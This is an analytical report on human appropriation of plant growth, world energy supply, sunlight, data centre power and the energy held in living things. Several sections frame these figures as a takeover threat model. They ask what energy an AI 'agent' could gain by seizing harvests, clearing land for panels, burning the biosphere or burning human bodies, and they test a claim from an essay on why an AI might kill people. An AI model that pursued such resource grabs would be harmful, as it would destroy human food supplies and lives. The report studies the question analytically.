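They are right about the gap between 3% and 39%. But Rojstaczer asked about the error within a single definition, and two calculations can agree while sharing an error. A better reason to reject the extremes of the 10–55% range is that they conflict with present harvests and land areas. Ten percent of potential growth is about 6 Gt, less than people now harvest from cropland alone. Fifty-five percent is 34 Gt, more than all cropland, built-up land and grazing land could together grow.

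### A doubling in a century

Krausmann and colleagues applied one definition to the whole period from 1910 to 2005, which makes their series more useful than a comparison of separate studies. HANPP rose from 6.9 Gt of carbon a year (13% of potential plant growth) to 14.8 Gt (25%). The estimated increase ranged from 99% to 129% under different assumptions about harvests, soil erosion and deforestation, so the doubling is fairly certain even if the absolute amounts are not.

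Population almost quadrupled over the same period, and economic output grew seventeenfold. HANPP per person therefore fell from 3.9 to 2.3 tonnes of carbon a year. The harvest per person hardly changed, because people ate more and richer food but burned less wood. Tractors also replaced draught animals, which had needed 15–20% of Austria's farmland and harvest before 1950.

HANPP per person fell mainly because crop yields rose. Growth lost through land change on cropland halved, from 235 to 117 grams of carbon per square metre, as fields came closer to matching the growth of the vegetation they had replaced. For each tonne of carbon that people obtained from plants, HANPP fell from about 2.1 tonnes in the early 20th century to 1.6 tonnes by 2005.

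Harvests can rise without HANPP rising in step. In Austria, HANPP above ground fell from about 60% to 50% of potential growth between 1830 and 1995, while population doubled and the harvest grew by 70%. This improvement relied on inputs that HANPP doesn't record, including fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation water and fossil fuel. Because harvests and HANPP can diverge, Haberl and colleagues regard as discredited the argument, made by some early readers of Vitousek's article, that population and the economy could not grow much more than twofold if people already took 40% of plant growth on land.

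Kastner and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion for 1910 to 2010 in *Land use intensification increasingly drives the spatiotemporal patterns*. Growth in HANPP slowed over the century, and more intensive land use became the main cause of change in every biome. Changes in the area of land used became less important everywhere except the tropics.

### Has the share fallen to 19%?

The 25% for 2005 and the 19% for 2020 seem to show that people have started to take less. Splitting each total into its parts suggests otherwise:

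| Gt of carbon a year | Krausmann and colleagues, 2005 | Matej and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 10.4, including fires | 10.3, with no entry for fires |
| Growth lost through land change | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| HANPP | 14.8 | 11.7 |

Fires made up 7% of HANPP in 2000, or about 1 Gt. Without them, the 2005 harvest would be roughly 9.3 Gt, so the harvest has grown by about a tenth since then. Nearly all the apparent fall in HANPP is in growth lost through land change, which depends on a model of the vegetation that would grow without human land use. On cropland, the estimate went from a loss of 1.6 Gt to a gain of 0.9 Gt. Fifteen years of better yields must explain some of that change but could hardly explain all of it. The two teams also used different vegetation models, land maps and estimates of how much cattle eat.

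In *Demand-side insights for steering human appropriation of net primary productivity*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) estimate HANPP at 14.9 Gt for 2017, nearly the same as the older figure for 2005. The safest reading is that HANPP is now around 12–15 Gt and that nobody has shown a recent decline.

Potential NPP is a large source of this uncertainty. Matej and colleagues list model estimates for the year 2000 of about 60 to 62 Gt, with one outlier at 78 Gt. If the true potential of every hectare were 31% higher than in their model, as the outlier would imply, and harvests stayed the same, HANPP would rise from 11.7 to about 15 Gt. It would still be about 19% of potential NPP, because potential NPP would rise too. HANPP therefore depends less on the choice of vegetation model when it is given as a percentage than when it is given in gigatonnes.

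Measurements only partly help researchers choose between models. Instruments on towers can record the total carbon that a patch of vegetation absorbs, but researchers must estimate NPP indirectly. In an estimate based on satellite data, land NPP stayed at about 54 Gt from 1982 to 2009, whereas in a model that many HANPP studies use, it rose from 55 to 59 Gt between 1980 and 2005 as carbon dioxide increased.

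### HANPP as a planetary boundary

Planetary boundaries are proposed limits on nine kinds of human pressure, beyond which the risk of destabilising the Earth's climate and ecosystems increases. Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*, proposed HANPP as a measure for one of them, how well the biosphere functions. Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) gives the boundary as 10%, the high-risk line as 20% and current HANPP as 30%. Biosphere integrity is still among seven crossed boundaries in the next edition, Caesar and Rockström's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026).

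Part of the difference between the 30% and the 19–25% above comes from the denominator. The boundary uses plant growth in the Holocene, the mild period since the last ice age. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* puts that growth at 55 Gt of carbon a year, so the boundary allows people to take about 5.5 Gt. Measured against 55 Gt, the recent estimates of HANPP come to 21–27%, which is above the high-risk line whichever dataset is used.

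The 10% limit is strict. People had already crossed it by 1910, when HANPP was 12.5% of Holocene growth. Sharing the 5.5 Gt of carbon it allows each year among 8.3 billion people would give each about 0.66 tonnes, half of Asia's 2005 HANPP per person, the lowest of any region.

The ecologist Steven Running proposed a much looser ceiling of 47% of potential land growth, estimating that the other 53% is out of reach because it is in roots, protected areas or remote wilderness. This is closer to an estimate of how much people could physically harvest than of how much they could safely harvest. Wang and colleagues adopt the ceiling and project that HANPP could pass it by 2035 in the scenario with the fastest growth. They report 11 Gt of unused room in 2017, but their own HANPP figure of 14.9 Gt would leave nearly 16 Gt. The comparison is also flawed because the ceiling excludes root growth, while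 HANPP normally includes the roots of harvested plants.

The argument for using HANPP is that people can't keep harvesting more than grows, and that plant growth is a better indicator of pressure on land than a limit on cropland area. In a statement from the University of Copenhagen (2023), Richardson argues that removing so much of nature's energy supply must contribute to the loss of species. Ecologists have disputed whether more plant growth always means more species, although a 2012 review of field studies found that it usually does. The few direct tests found more species where more NPP remains after harvest. Nobody has detailed maps of how many species each place has lost, so the claim that HANPP causes the losses remains largely untested.

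A single worldwide limit is even harder to justify. In *Breaching planetary boundaries*, Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues (2025) mapped HANPP and a second measure of ecological disruption for every year since 1600. They set local thresholds by comparing both measures with independent signs of damage, and found that 60% of land is now past the local boundary and 38% is at high risk. They left the threshold for the whole planet to future research. HANPP helps show where ecosystems are under pressure, but the 10% limit is a cautious policy choice, not a measured point at which the biosphere fails.

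### Plant growth in terawatts

A gigatonne of carbon a year is equivalent to about 1.17 terawatts, so the 2020 figures convert as follows:

| Flow on land | Gt of carbon a year | Terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Potential NPP | 62.3 | 73 |
| Actual NPP | 61.0 | 71 |
| NPP remaining after harvest | 50.6 | 59 |
| Harvest | 10.3 | 12 |
| HANPP | 11.7 | 14 |

Krausmann and colleagues' figure of 14.8 Gt for 2005 converts to 17 terawatts, and Haberl and colleagues' figure of 15.6 Gt for 2000 converts to 18 terawatts. Society's commercial energy use is similar. Paudel and colleagues give it as 600–700 exajoules a year, or 19–22 terawatts.

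HANPP and commercial energy use are close in the early 21st century by coincidence. In 1910, HANPP was 8 terawatts, while commercial energy use was about 1 terawatt, nearly all of it from coal. Since then, HANPP has roughly doubled and energy use has grown about twentyfold.

HANPP and commercial energy use also measure different things. Commercial energy is fuel and electricity that somebody supplies, whereas HANPP includes straw that rots in the field and plant growth that never took place. In 2000, people used only about 40% of HANPP, equivalent to 7 terawatts. Livestock feed accounted for 4.4 terawatts of this, wood for 1.2 and plant food that people ate directly for 1.0. Adding HANPP to energy use would count some energy twice, because both include fuelwood and biofuels. These supplied about 50 exajoules a year, or 1.6 terawatts, when Krausmann and colleagues wrote.

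For an AI that wanted energy, the relevant quantity is the plant matter that exists. Taking every harvest on Earth would give it 12 terawatts before losses in collection and drying, and would leave people with almost nothing to eat except fish and stored food. Taking all plant growth on land would give it about 71 terawatts.

Growing plants for energy takes a lot of land, even when it is managed well. Krausmann and colleagues calculated that HANPP would reach 27–29% of potential plant growth by 2050 if past trends continued. Producing an extra 250 exajoules of bioenergy a year, or 8 terawatts, would raise it to 44%, even with further gains in efficiency.

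### Missing the quality of growth and the sea

HANPP measures only the amount of plant growth. A pine plantation and an ancient forest that grow equally fast have the same actual NPP, although they support very different animals. A farmer who doubles growth with fertiliser and leaves half of the increase in the field lowers HANPP, even if the fertiliser pollutes a nearby river. For this reason, Haberl and colleagues recommend using HANPP alongside other measures of land use.

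The standard estimates also leave out the sea, which is a larger gap. Marine algae and plants turn about 50 Gt of carbon into new growth each year, nearly as much as land plants, although they make up only a tiny part of the world's living matter. Including them adds almost 60 terawatts and brings the world total to about 130 terawatts. The BioNumbers figure of 0.21 watts per square metre of the planet gives 107 terawatts, so the total is uncertain by at least a fifth. Counting marine growth in the total lowers people's share from 19–25% to about 10–14%.

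That calculation ignores fishing, which is hard to fit into the formula. People catch roughly 80 million tonnes of wild sea fish a year, containing about 12 million tonnes of carbon. Animals typically pass on about a tenth of the energy they eat to whatever eats them. A sardine that feeds on tiny animals is two steps above the algae, so its carbon required about 100 times as much algal growth. A fish one step higher required 1,000 times as much. The catch would therefore have required 1.2 Gt of algal growth if it were all sardines and 12 Gt if it were all larger predators, or 2–24% of marine NPP.

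Even then, catching a fish does not remove algae from the food web the way cutting wheat removes wheat, because other animals ate the algae long before the fish was caught. Marine biologists would need a different definition of what people take, and the Planetary Health Check was still preparing a measure for the sea in 2025.

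## Comparing human power use with sunlight

People use energy at a rate of about 19 terawatts, and sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 173,000 terawatts. Human use is 0.011% of that, so an hour of sunlight carries about as much energy as the world economy uses in a year. The human figure ranges from 18 to 21 terawatts, depending on the year and the accounting rules. This difference hardly affects the comparison with sunlight, but it does affect comparisons with smaller energy flows, such as plant growth or heat from Earth's interior.

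### Total energy supply in 2025

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts total energy supply in 2025 at 600.3 exajoules, or an average of 19.0 terawatts. It was the first year above 600 exajoules. Supply grew by 1.7% in 2025 and by an average of 1.4% a year over the past decade. Many authors still use a figure of 18 terawatts, which matches the Energy Institute's total of 568.6 exajoules for 2022.

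The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, has a higher total. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives 655 exajoules for 2025, or 20.8 terawatts. Setting the two counts side by side shows where the gap comes from:

| Source of energy, 2025 | Energy Institute (exajoules) | IEA (exajoules) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 201 | 194 |
| Natural gas | 151 | 149 |
| Coal | 166 | 179 |
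| Nuclear | 31 | 31 |
| Renewables, including hydropower | 52 | 101 |
| Total | 600 | 655 |

Nearly all of the gap is in renewables, and most of that part is biomass. The Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels and renewables used to generate electricity. It leaves out the firewood, charcoal and dung that people burn in simple stoves, which supply roughly 20 exajoules a year, and much of the wood and plant waste that factories and homes burn for heat. The IEA includes all of these, so fossil fuels supply 80% of the energy in its count, compared with 86% in the Energy Institute's.

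The omission is most obvious in poor countries. The Energy Institute gives a world average of 73 gigajoules per person a year, or 2,300 watts. Americans average 8,600 watts and Indians 850. In eastern Africa the figure is only 142 watts, not much more than a human body uses, because most households there cook with wood or charcoal, which the figure leaves out.

The coal and oil rows differ by several exajoules in opposite directions, perhaps partly because the Energy Institute counts liquid fuel made from coal as oil.

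### Counting wind, solar and nuclear power

A coal-fired power station turns well under half of the energy in its coal into electricity, but statisticians count all the energy in the coal. Wind turbines and solar panels burn no fuel, so there are two reasonable ways to count their energy.

Both organisations now use the simpler method of counting the electricity itself, but for nuclear power they count the heat from the reactor. The Energy Institute estimates this heat by assuming that a third of it becomes electricity. According to the IEA, nuclear plants generated 2,858 terawatt-hours in 2025 and solar panels nearly 2,700 (a terawatt-hour is 0.0036 exajoules). Although these amounts are almost equal, nuclear power enters the totals as 31 exajoules and solar power as just under 10.

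The other approach is the substitution method, which counts the fossil fuel that a power station would have burned to generate the same electricity. The Energy Institute used it until 2024, as Evans and Nam explain in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy* (2026). Hydropower, wind and solar power supplied about 36 exajoules of electricity in 2025. A power station that is 40% efficient would have needed 90 exajoules of fuel to generate the same amount. Applying the same efficiency to nuclear power lowers its figure by about 5 exajoules, so the total comes to around 650 exajoules, or 20.6 terawatts. This total is almost the same as the IEA's, but only by coincidence, because the IEA's count adds firewood and this one adds fuel that nobody burned.

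Evans and Nam report that about two-thirds of the energy supply turns into waste heat in engines, power stations and other equipment before doing any useful work. That leaves about 6 terawatts of useful energy. In transport, only 20 of the 105 units of energy that go in move people or goods. An economy that ran on solar electricity would avoid most of these losses, so it could provide the same services with much less than 19 terawatts. Electricity already plays a large part. The world generated 32,132 terawatt-hours of it in 2025, an average of 3.7 terawatts.

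The best figure for present comparisons is 19 terawatts. Readers who want to include firewood should use 21.

### From the top of the atmosphere to the ground

Satellites measure the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere. At Earth's average distance from the Sun, a square metre facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts, a value known as the solar constant. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with the same radius as the planet, 6.371 million metres, so the total is

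π × (6.371 × 10⁶)² × 1,361 ≈ 1.735 × 10¹⁷ W

which authors round to either 173,000 or 174,000 terawatts. The surface of a sphere has four times the area of such a disc. Averaged over day and night and over all latitudes, each square metre at the top of the atmosphere therefore receives a quarter of 1,361 watts, or 340.

The sunlight reaching Earth is about 7% stronger in early January, when Earth is nearest the Sun, than in early July. The Sun's output also rises and falls by about 0.1% over the 11-year sunspot cycle, which changes the power reaching Earth by around 170 terawatts, nine times what people use.

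Slightly more than half of the sunlight gets to the ground:

| Sunlight | Watts per square metre of Earth | Terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the top of the atmosphere | 340 | 173,000 |
| Reflected by clouds, air and dust | 75 | 38,000 |
| Absorbed in the air | 80 | 41,000 |
| Reaching the surface | 185 | 94,000 |
| Reflected by the surface | 25 | 13,000 |
| Absorbed by the surface | 160 | 82,000 |

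Clouds reflect most of the sunlight that the atmosphere sends back to space, while water vapour absorbs most of what the atmosphere retains, and ozone and dust absorb smaller amounts. The surface reflects about an eighth of the light that reaches it, though fresh snow reflects most of it and the open sea very little. Published comparisons often confuse the last few rows. The 160 watts per square metre that this report compared with plant growth earlier is the amount the surface absorbs, but the full 185 watts is available to a solar panel or a leaf.

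Satellites measure the incoming and reflected light directly, so those totals are accurate to within a percent or two. The split between light absorbed by the air and by the surface is less certain, because it depends on ground stations, which are scarce at sea. An error of 5 watts per square metre in the surface figure is quite possible. Across the whole Earth, that is 2,500 terawatts, or about 130 times human energy use. The amounts also change over time. Earth reflects over 1 watt per square metre less than it did in 2000, mainly because of changes in cloud and the loss of ice, so it now absorbs at least 500 terawatts more.

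### The human share

With 173,500 terawatts arriving, the human share is

19.0 ÷ 173,500 ≈ 0.00011

or 0.011%. The 18 terawatts of 2022 would give 0.010% and the IEA's total 0.012%. The claim that an hour of sunlight matches a year of human energy use follows from the same numbers:

600.3 × 10¹⁸ J ÷ 1.735 × 10¹⁷ W ≈ 3,460 seconds

which is 58 minutes. The claim is right for sunlight at the top of the atmosphere. People often repeat it about sunlight reaching the ground, where it takes an hour and three-quarters. Land alone receives about 27,500 terawatts, so the sunlight falling on land takes about six hours to deliver as much energy as people use in a year.

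### Why nobody can collect all of it

Almost half of the sunlight that hits the atmosphere never reaches the surface, and 71% of the rest falls on the sea. Solar collectors could float there, but they would have to survive storms and salt. A collector in space would avoid clouds and night, and it could gather sunlight that would otherwise miss Earth, which receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's output.

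Conversion causes the next large loss. A solar cell made of a single material can turn at most about a third of sunlight into electricity. It can't absorb most of the infrared light, and it wastes part of the energy of blue light as heat. Cells that stack several materials have reached nearly 48% in the laboratory under concentrated light, but the panels that companies sell today convert around 22%. Dust, hot weather, wiring and electronics take away roughly another 15% of the output. The overall efficiency is then

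0.22 × 0.85 ≈ 0.19

and an average square metre of panel on Earth's surface delivers about 35 watts. Panels over every square metre of land, including mountains and Antarctica, would generate around 5,200 terawatts. That is 3% of the sunlight reaching the planet and 270 times what people now use.

The sunlight that people don't collect keeps the surface warm, evaporates the water that falls as rain, drives the winds and feeds plants. Collecting most of it would disrupt all of these processes, and the collected energy would still turn into heat once people used it.

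### Solar panels for 19 terawatts

The area of panels needed is the power divided by the output per square metre:

19.0 × 10¹² W ÷ 34.6 W/m² ≈ 5.5 × 10¹¹ m²

This is 550,000 km², about the size of mainland France, or 66 square metres for each person alive. The area needed depends on the climate. It would be 390,000 km² in the Sahara, where the ground receives about 260 watts per square metre, and more than 900,000 km² in Britain, where the ground receives around 110 watts.

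A solar farm takes up more land than its panels cover, because the rows must be spaced to avoid shading one another and the site also needs room for roads and equipment. Panels cover about 35% of a typical site, so 550,000 km² of them would occupy around 1.6 million km². This is about the same area as the world's built-up land, and equals about 1% of all land and 3% of the area that people farm.

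That estimate overstates the land needed because it replaces all of the present energy supply, including the two-thirds that turns into waste heat. Replacing only the 6 terawatts of useful energy would take a third of the land. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's review, Phil MacDonald, head of the energy think tank Ember, notes that an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol or diesel one. But the estimate also ignores the need to store energy for night and winter, which would increase the land needed. Batteries lose perhaps a tenth of the electricity they store, and storing summer sunlight for winter as hydrogen or another fuel would waste more than half.

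The world is still far from building this much. Solar output averaged 0.31 terawatts in 2025, so it would have to grow about 60-fold. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports a record increase of 600 terawatt-hours that year. If output rose by that amount every year, it would take about 270 years to reach 19 terawatts. But output more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, and if it kept doubling every three years, it would take about 18 years. Neither figure is a forecast. An agent that could build quickly would probably be limited by factories, metals and power lines well before it ran short of suitable land.

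### How plants compare

Plants capture far less of the sunlight than panels do, and plant physiologists can trace where the rest goes. For every 100 units of solar energy that reach a wheat, rice or tree leaf in warm conditions, the most that can remain after each step is as follows:

| Step | Units left |
|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the leaf | 100 |
| Light of wavelengths the leaf can use | 49 |
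| After some of it bounces off or passes through | 44 |
| After the surplus energy of blue light turns to heat | 37 |
| After the leaf makes sugar | 13 |
| After photorespiration | 6.5 |
| After the plant's own respiration | 4.6 |

Most plants lose energy to photorespiration. The enzyme that captures carbon dioxide sometimes captures oxygen instead, and the plant uses energy to correct this. Maize and sugar cane avoid most of this loss by concentrating carbon dioxide around the enzyme. This also takes some energy, but their maximum efficiency is still higher, at about 6%.

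Real plants fall well short of these limits. The best crops reach 2–4% over a growing season. Most fields average below 1% over a whole year, because they are bare or dormant for months and water or nutrients run short. Land plants turn the 27,500 terawatts of sunlight on land into about 71 terawatts of growth, an efficiency of 0.26%. At sea the efficiency is roughly 0.09%, because much of the open ocean has very few nutrients.

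An average square metre of land produces about half a watt of plant growth, while a square metre of solar panel produces 35 watts of electricity. Supplying 19 terawatts from plants would take 27% of all plant growth on land, even with no losses in harvesting or burning. Solar panels, including the gaps between them, would take up 1% of the land.

Unlike solar panels, plants build and repair themselves and store the energy they collect. They grow from seed without a factory, which would matter to an agent with little equipment. But for an agent that can make many solar panels, a field is worth much more as a site for panels than as a source of fuel.

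### Wind, geothermal heat and tides

Other energy flows on Earth are tiny compared with sunlight, though several are larger than human energy use. The table lists them and the human flows discussed below.

| Flow | Terawatts | Compared with human energy supply |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere | 173,000 | 9,100 times |
| Sunlight absorbed by the surface | 82,000 | 4,300 times |
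| Wind at all heights | About 1,000 | About 50 times |
| Plant growth on land and at sea | About 130 | 7 times |
| Heat from Earth's interior | 47 | 2.5 times |
| Human energy supply | 19 | 1 |
| Tides | 3.7 | 19% |
| Human metabolism | 0.83 | 4% |
| All data centres | 0.055 | 0.3% |

Wind gets its energy from sunlight, which sets the air moving by heating the tropics more than the poles. Wind energy is created and lost to friction at a rate of about 1,000 terawatts, mostly far above the reach of turbines. Estimates of how much turbines near the ground could extract range from about 20 terawatts to over 400. They differ so much because each turbine slows the wind for those behind it, and researchers disagree about how quickly faster air from above restores the wind's speed. Turbines now produce about 0.3 terawatts.

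Some of the heat inside the Earth comes from radioactive elements in the rock, and the rest is left over from the planet's formation. It flows out at only 0.09 watts per square metre, far too little to collect except where hot rock lies near the surface. Geothermal plants instead use heat that the rock has stored over thousands of years, so they usually remove it faster than the flow replaces it.

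Tides get their energy from Earth's rotation, which slows very slightly under the pull of the Moon and Sun. Most of their 3.7 terawatts is lost to friction in shallow seas and to turbulence over undersea ridges. People already generate as much electrical power as all the world's tides dissipate.

An agent that wanted much more power than people use could therefore get it from sunlight at Earth's surface, and perhaps from wind. Tides and geothermal heat would add little. Nuclear fuel is another possible source, but it is a stock, so its power output depends on how fast the agent uses it.

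### The power of human bodies

A human body uses about 100 watts, averaged over day and night, so 8.3 billion people use 0.83 terawatts. This is 4% of human energy supply and 0.0005% of incoming sunlight. Machines, buildings and fires account for 23 times as much power as human bodies. The brain uses about 20 of each person's 100 watts, or 0.17 terawatts for all human brains.

Metabolism is something people spend, and very little of it could be recovered. A body turns its food into heat at 37°C. The most work that any engine can extract from heat depends on the gap between the hot and cold sides, measured from absolute zero. With surrounding air at 20°C, the limit is

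(310 − 293) ÷ 310 ≈ 5.5%

or about 5.5 watts per person. All of humanity, wired up to perfect engines, would yield 0.045 terawatts, and real engines working across so small a gap would manage only a fraction of that. Keeping people alive as a power source makes no sense, because burning their food in an ordinary power station would produce several times more electricity than even the perfect engines could.

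Feeding people takes far more plant energy than they metabolise. In 2000, livestock feed and the plants people ate directly came to 5.4 terawatts, about nine times what the population metabolised. Most of the difference goes into keeping livestock alive.

### Data centres and AI

Data centres are buildings full of servers that run websites, online storage, company software and AI. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimated in April 2025 that they used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. A 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the figure for 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours, 17% more. That is an average of 55 gigawatts (0.055 terawatts), which is 1.5% of the world's electricity and about a third of the power used by all human brains.

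Other estimates are much higher. Evans and Nam report a figure of 788 terawatt-hours for the same year, or 90 gigawatts, from the Energy Institute's review, which first included data centres in 2026. That figure combines a commercial database of data centres with assumptions about how heavily each one runs and how much power goes on cooling. Few operators publish meter readings, so it is hard to say which estimate is closer. Even the higher one is under 0.5% of human energy supply.

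AI accounts for only part of this electricity. The IEA reports that consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, but its summary gives no total for them. The growth rates do set an upper limit. If these centres used an amount A in 2025, they used A ÷ 1.5 the year before, so their consumption grew by a third of A. Consumption by all data centres grew by 485 − 415 = 70 terawatt-hours. As long as the other data centres did not use less than before,

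A ÷ 3 ≤ 70, so A ≤ 210 terawatt-hours

or 24 gigawatts. This is about 0.13% of human energy supply. The limit is not exact for AI as such, because ordinary data centres also run some AI, and AI-focused ones do some other work.

The IEA expects all data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts, and expects AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption. It reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people are using AI more, and generating video or having an AI carry out a long series of steps can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. Shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections make much faster growth before 2030 less likely.

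AI's indirect effects on energy use could be larger than its own consumption. The IEA estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% by 2035, which is 0.2 to 0.8 terawatts at today's level of use. Well-documented uses of AI to run factories, buildings and vehicles more efficiently could save over 13 exajoules a year (0.4 terawatts) by then.

Today's consumption is also a poor predictor of how much power AI systems might use later. Tripling in five years means growing by about 25% a year. If AI-focused data centres started at 24 gigawatts and their power use grew at that rate, they would use 19 terawatts in about 30 years, as much as all of humanity uses now. Land would still receive over 1,400 times that much power from sunlight.

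## How much energy burning living things would yield

Burning every living thing on Earth would release about 2 × 10²² joules. That equals 34 years of human energy use at today's rate, but only 33 hours of the sunlight that reaches the planet. All human bodies together would release about 4 × 10¹⁸ joules, enough to run the world economy for two to four days. These are gross figures, and an agent could collect the energy only once.

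### Checking Soares's tenfold claim

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight over the same area. He adds that he was recalling the figure from memory and hadn't done the calculation for years.

Freitas reached the same ratio in his paper on self-copying robots, and he lists his assumptions. Each square metre of land carries 10 kg of living matter, and each kilogram contains 10 megajoules of recoverable energy, which makes 10⁸ joules. For sunlight, he takes only visible light, at its noon strength under a clear sky (100 to 400 watts per square metre), and lets it shine for eight hours:

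400 W × 28,800 s ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷ J

The ratio is then about nine. With the weakest light in his range it would be 35.

His figure for living matter is still about right. The 2018 census estimates that life on land, not counting deep microbes, holds 470 Gt of carbon, or 3.2 kg per square metre. At 37 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, burning it would release 117 megajoules per square metre. His figure for sunlight is too low because it leaves out infrared light, which solar collectors can also use. Averaged over day and night, the ground receives 185 watts per square metre at all wavelengths, or 16 megajoules a day. The corrected ratio for land is 117 ÷ 16, or about 7 days of sunlight.

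The average conceals large differences between places:

| Surface | Carbon in living things (kg per m²) | Energy (MJ per m²) | Equivalent days of average sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense tropical forest | 20 | 740 | 46 |
| Average forest | 8.7 | 320 | 20 |
| Average land | 3.2 | 117 | 7 |
| Cropland near harvest | 0.6 | 23 | 1.4 |
| Sea | 0.017 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Whole planet | 1.1 | 40 | 2.5 |

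The row for average forest relies on *The Woody Planet*, which reports that forests store close to 80% of the world's biomass. Applying that share to the 450 Gt of carbon in plants gives 360 Gt, spread over 41 million km² of forest. At sea, everything alive under a square metre of surface contains about as much energy as an hour of average sunlight.

Soares's figure is therefore right to within a factor of two for land, but too high for the whole planet and too low for forests. He said he was recalling it from memory, and the error doesn't affect his argument much.

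### One fire against one day

Choosing a day as the period of comparison affects the result far more than any of these corrections. Over a year, an average square metre of ground receives 5,800 megajoules of sunlight, about 50 times what burning its living matter would release.

One reader similarly replied to Soares that the square metre holds so much energy only because it has accumulated sunlight for a long time. Regrowing a forest takes much longer than the nine or ten years that total plant growth would suggest, because most new growth goes into leaves and fine roots that soon die and decay.

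Another reader answered that an AI might as well burn the biosphere first and then put solar panels on top. This is a good reply, since an AI that wanted the land for panels would have to clear it anyway and would get the wood as a by-product. But the fuel would add little to the value of the site, because a square metre of panel generates as much electricity in about five weeks as there was chemical energy in the vegetation it replaced.

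### The energy in all life and in other fuels

For the whole planet, the calculation is

550 × 10¹² kg of carbon × 37 × 10⁶ J/kg ≈ 2.0 × 10²² J

Given the census's uncertainty factor of 1.7, burning all living things would yield 12 to 35 zettajoules. Schramski and colleagues get 19 zettajoules using a slightly lower energy value. About 15% of the carbon is in deep microbes, and collecting them would require crushing enormous amounts of rock. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that 320 Gt of the carbon is above ground, mostly in tree trunks. Burning that portion would yield about 12 zettajoules, or 20 years of present human energy use.

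Freitas estimates the total at about 10²³ joules, which is five times too high. He starts with a carbon figure twice that of the census and multiplies the fresh weight of all life by 19 megajoules per kilogram, the heat value of dry wood. Fresh living matter contains only about half as much energy per kilogram, as he himself assumed when calculating the energy in a square metre.

The same stock is much larger relative to the energy people eat. Schramski and colleagues divided the energy in the world's plants by the food energy humanity needs each year, and found that the plants in 2000 held enough to feed everyone for 1,029 years. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since most plant matter is inedible. With 8.3 billion people, the figure would be about 760 years.

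Fossil fuels are the obvious alternative for an agent that wants something to burn. *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2 Have the Same Degree of "Greenness" and Relevance to "Fossil C"?* lists 607 Gt of carbon in coal, 167 in oil and 167 in natural gas. Coal gives about 39 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, oil 50 and gas 65, because oil and gas contain more hydrogen. The total is

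607 × 0.039 + 167 × 0.050 + 167 × 0.065 ≈ 43 zettajoules

or about twice the energy in all life. Schramski and colleagues use a slightly lower figure, under 40 zettajoules, for the fossil fuel that people could recover. The table adds their estimate for nuclear fuel and two much larger stocks:

| Stock | Energy (zettajoules) | Compared with all life |
|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 0.004 | 0.0002 times |
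| All living things | 20 | 1 |
| Coal, oil and gas reserves | 43 | 2 times |
| All coal, including undiscovered deposits | 400–800 | 20–40 times |
| Recoverable nuclear fuel | 500 | 25 times |
| Deuterium in seawater, if fused | 16 billion | 800 million times |

Using deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, would require fusion reactors, and no fusion power station is running yet. Existing technology can burn coal, whose energy is also far more concentrated than a forest's. A coal seam one metre thick holds about 34,000 megajoules under each square metre, nearly 300 times as much as the living matter on an average square metre of land.

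### Two estimates for human bodies

The first estimate starts from carbon. Humanity contains 0.062 to 0.095 Gt of it, with 0.075 Gt as a reasonable middle value. The 37 megajoules per kilogram used for life as a whole is too low here, because it describes wood. Fat gives about 52 megajoules per kilogram of carbon and protein about 45, so a body with equal weights of the two gives about 49:

0.075 × 10¹² kg × 49 × 10⁶ J/kg ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁸ J

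The range of carbon values gives 3.0 to 4.7 × 10¹⁸ joules.

The second estimate comes from archaeology and counts fat and protein directly. In *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic*, Cole (2017) investigated whether prehistoric people ate one another mainly for food. He combined published chemical analyses of four men's bodies and found that the fat and protein in an average man of 66 kg contain 143,771 kilocalories, or about 600 megajoules.

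That is food energy, which is less than the heat from burning. People don't fully oxidise protein but excrete its nitrogen as urea, which still contains energy. *Effect of nutritional recovery with soybean flour diet on body composition*, a study of rats, uses 16.7 kilojoules per gram for protein and 37.7 for fat in food, but 24 and 40 for protein and fat in the body.

Cole's total is what one would expect from about 11 kg of protein and 11 kg of fat. Burning them would release

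11 × 24 + 11 × 40 ≈ 700 MJ

or 10.7 megajoules per kilogram of body weight. Cole scales his adult figure by weight to estimate the value for children, and the same method gives 530 megajoules for the worldwide average of 50 kg. For 8.3 billion people, the total is 4.4 × 10¹⁸ joules.

The two estimates are within 20% of each other, but they aren't fully independent because both assume the same mix of fat and protein. Fat is the main uncertainty. Cole's total implies a mix with only 17% fat, which is lean by modern standards. If the average person were 25% fat, the total would be nearly 6 × 10¹⁸ joules. A range of 3 to 6 × 10¹⁸ joules therefore covers the plausible cases. Human bodies contain about 0.02% of the energy in all life.

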